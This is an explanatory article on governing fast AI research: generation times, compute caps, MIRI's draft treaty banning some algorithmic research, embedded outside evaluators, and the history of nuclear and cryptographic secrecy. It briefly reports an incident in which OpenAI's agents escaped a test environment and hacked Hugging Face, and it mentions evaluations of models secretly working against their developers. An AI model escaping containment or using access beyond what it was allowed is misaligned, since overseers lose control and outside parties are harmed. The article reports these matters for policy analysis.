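Even in a strong feedback loop, each cycle takes time. Ord calls this time the generation time in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It includes designing an improvement, training a new model and putting that model to work on the next improvement. Many economic models leave out this delay and treat progress as continuous, which can make predicted capability rise to infinity by a certain date.

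Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time if the generation time has a minimum. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and each doubling halves the time the next one takes. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed would eventually grow 16-fold a year and never become infinite.

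Growth with a minimum generation time can still be extremely fast, especially if each round brings a larger improvement than the last. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. He also warns that AI could be dangerous without one, for example if it made research ten times as fast.

Ord's argument weakens any conclusion from the 9% and 15% figures. Whether progress would run away depends on how the feedback changes in the future, which a measurement at one moment can't show. A value above the threshold is evidence that progress may speed up, but it could fall later, and a value below the threshold could rise. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check.

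Limits on compute would also affect the generation time. A training run that takes three months would take about six on half as many chips, so a limit on hardware would lengthen each generation. A cap on the size of training runs could shorten generations, because companies could finish the largest legal run sooner as they bought more chips.

### What would a cap stop?

The effect depends both on what governments limit and on which view of research is right.

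| If this is true | A cap on the size of training runs | A limit on the total number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments reveal most improvements | Hardly slows discovery | Slows it only if very strict |
| Experiments must be nearly as large as frontier runs | Can make research under the cap easier | Slows discovery |
| The biggest gains appear only in large models | Prevents developers from using them above the cap | Delays them by making large runs harder |
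| AI researchers can make up for missing experiments | Allows rapid progress below the cap | Slows progress at first, but better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers |
| AI researchers still need many experiments | Leaves those experiments mostly unaffected | Keeps progress close to the pace of experiments |

A cap on training runs seems to limit what developers can do with new algorithms more than it limits their ability to discover them. Companies can still use the capped models for research and run many small experiments. This weakness matters more if AI research becomes mostly automated, because the models allowed under a cap may be good enough to improve their successors.

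A limit on hardware would probably slow research more, because companies could run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. But it would have to cover the chips companies already own. A halt to chip production would stop the chip-production loop and prevent improvements in chip technology from reaching new machines, but companies could still run the software loop on their existing chips.

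## Can algorithmic research be monitored or restricted directly?

A cap on training runs would leave companies free to look for better algorithms, so some researchers want governments to control that research too. To do so, governments would have to be able to find out who is doing the research and what they have discovered.

### What can outsiders see?

An algorithmic improvement may change only a few lines of a training program. One of the most valuable changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested only moved a rescaling step inside the network, which an engineer could do in minutes. Such a change needs no permit or power line, and anyone who hears about it can copy it for free. Most of the work around it, such as fixing software and comparing test results, looks like ordinary engineering. Researchers often don't know whether an idea matters until they try it in a larger model.

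Observers can still learn something from the people and resources that research needs:

| What to watch | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People | Who has the skills, where they work, whether they suddenly change jobs | What they are working on |
| Large experiments | Unusual use of many chips | Ideas that researchers test on a few chips |
| Publications | New methods, and subjects on which people stop publishing | Company secrets |
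| Internal code and records | Which methods a company uses and how fast its models improve | Work that staff keep out of the records |
| Use of AI models | How much research a company hands over to AI | Models running on unmonitored chips |

Governments can partly track people, large experiments and publications from outside a company. To see internal code or records of model use, they need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access.

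### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict both compute and research. The MIRI team that wrote it wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far better than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The team fears that superintelligence built sooner could escape human control and cause human extinction.

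The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would organise inspections and update the limits, which start at these levels:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers hand over their code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and need permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
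| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The main ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded that limit more than threefold. Existing models get a stricter limit because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't recall downloaded models, but they could ban large modifications to them.

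Within 120 days, each country would also have to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and register its chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their 8-bit speed, 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models under supervision.

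Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute because they expect the compute limits to fail otherwise. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a little over four years after the agreement began, developers could do with 10^22 FLOP what had taken 10^24, without being monitored. A sudden breakthrough, or a new kind of AI that needs much less hardware, could undermine the limits sooner.

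The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs
- ways of training across many unmonitored sites or getting around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (legal but monitored) or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on a specific use, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

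### How would inspectors check a research ban?

Inspectors would mainly monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are probably critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also check training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for unapproved methods, which would be evidence of secret research.

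Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. Whistleblowing is more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each participant independently had a 2% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it is about 98% for a project of 200 people, but only about 10% for a project of five. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

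Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own secret laboratory. Each would then have to rely on its intelligence services to watch the other. A country that kept breaking the rules could face sanctions, then sabotage or, as a last resort, military attacks on its AI hardware.

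Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and describe the numerical limits in their plan as guesses. They also find it hard to predict how well the checks would work, and they see no political will for the agreement today.

### Where could a research ban fail?

The first difficulty is deciding what to ban. A better way of training a medical model may work just as well for a chatbot. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a safety technique, but this method, in which people rate a model's answers, also made chatbots much more useful. Scale-dependent improvements are especially hard to classify because they may look unimportant in a small experiment. Officials could avoid missing relevant research by banning more, but the ban would then cover much of computer science and chip engineering.

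A ban on teaching and publishing would also restrict speech, and in the United States it would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. A government could also use the interviews and job tracking to intimidate scientists for other reasons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but think that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater risk.

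Secret state programmes are a further problem. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, points out that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may keep them out of classified research as well. Even an honest state would struggle to prove it had no such programme. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. But a government that recruited many of the world's few hundred key researchers would probably attract attention.

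Interviews and job tracking would be much less useful if AI systems did the research. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 could not contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker now that AI has measurably sped up research at Anthropic. The exemption for small clusters makes the problem worse. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold almost two copies of DeepSeek-V3. If an open model of that size became good at AI research, anyone with such a cluster could run it without registering, although testing its ideas would take more compute.

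### Reporting and outside evaluators

Governments could monitor research without banning any of it. Barnett wants developers to report to governments, particularly on how far AI has automated their research. He also suggests interviews, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors, like those in American nuclear power plants. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it does not require them to measure how much AI speeds up their research.

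Company reports alone may not be enough. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the report's private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public statement was defensible. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

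METR, an outside group, then examined the same question. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

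The public can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions as commercially necessary and said that full disclosure risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The company benefits from that argument, but it is plausible, because competitors may learn from such evidence how to speed up their own research. An evaluator or regulator can review the evidence confidentially, but everyone else then has to trust their judgement.

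That investigation was separate from a newer programme of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six researchers have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their reports but can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. The evaluators may therefore see new algorithms that they can't describe in public.

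OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only the access its study needs.

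In the past, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it. Access to the development process would also let evaluators notice when research speeds up. However, evaluators have no power to slow it down, and most of their current work concerns whether models behave safely.

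A draft US federal bill would create independent organisations to check developers' safety, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft did not force companies to follow the organisations' recommendations, although an aide to one of the sponsors said the final bill would.

### Calls to slow down together

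No laboratory wants to slow its research while competitors continue. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted governments to be able to slow research if it later became necessary. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

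Others have since asked the companies to act themselves. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws urged the leading laboratories to coordinate the pace of development. Amodei also called for a slowdown that month. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Later in September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't limit research.

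### Keeping methods secret

Companies already try to keep competitors from learning their methods. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. But such secrets are easy to take out of a company. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. They said he had pasted the contents into a note-taking program and uploaded them to a personal account.

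Competitors can also rediscover a method without stealing it. Knowing that the method exists, and roughly what it achieves, helps them decide what to try. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, its first reasoning model, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its main training method.

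Governments could help companies protect their methods. Scher and colleagues mention the US "deemed export" rule, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can require an export licence. But BIS has repealed its unused control on model weights, and export law generally exempts published research.

Researchers could also agree not to publish the riskiest work. Biologists did something similar at the Asilomar conference in 1975, when they adopted voluntary rules against certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In AI, an obvious candidate is research on training models across many small clusters, because it would help people evade hardware monitoring. But voluntary restraint fails once a single capable group publishes, and Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish these methods.

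### What happened with nuclear weapons and cryptography?

Governments have tried to hold back knowledge before, with mixed results:

| What they held back | From whom | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build an atomic bomb | The Soviet Union | 4 years (1945–1949) | Spies and Soviet research |
| The design of the hydrogen bomb | The public | 28 years (1951–1979) | A journalist worked out the main principle |
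| Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages | Academic researchers | About 6 years (1970–1976) | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers | Academic researchers | About 16 years (1974–1990) | Independent discovery |
| Strong encryption in exported software | Foreign buyers | Until 2000, with many leaks | Free software, lawsuits and pressure from industry |

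#### Nuclear physics

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. A group in Paris refused and published evidence that such a reaction was possible. American journals began to hold back papers on nuclear fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the lack of papers in 1942, guessed from it that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

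Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

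Secrecy about ideas was not the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons for most countries. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. A country that wants a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires large industrial plants. Inspectors can monitor those plants, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

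AI chips play a similar role to uranium and plutonium, but the comparison has limits. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. Better bomb designs need less, but physical limits prevent the amount from falling threefold every year. Every new bomb also needs its own material, while anyone who has a trained model can copy it. During World War II, the American government controlled nearly all the country's research on the bomb, whereas private companies in several countries lead AI research.

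#### Cryptography

The United States classed encryption as a military technology and restricted its export until 1996, then kept looser controls until 2000. For much of the 1990s, American companies could usually export only software with short keys, typically 40 bits. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such key in about eight days with spare computers. The controls therefore weakened the products that many foreigners used.

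US export licensing rules did not stop knowledge of encryption from spreading. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Supporters also printed the program's source code in a book, which they could legally export, and people in Europe scanned it back into computers. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court reached a new decision.

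PGP ran on any personal computer, so a person with the code had everything they needed. A frontier training method is less useful to someone with few chips, particularly if most of its benefit appears at large scale. Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption everywhere, so they lobbied against the controls. AI companies, by contrast, profit from keeping their best methods to themselves, which gives them a reason to help governments keep algorithms secret but not to accept a ban on developing new ones.
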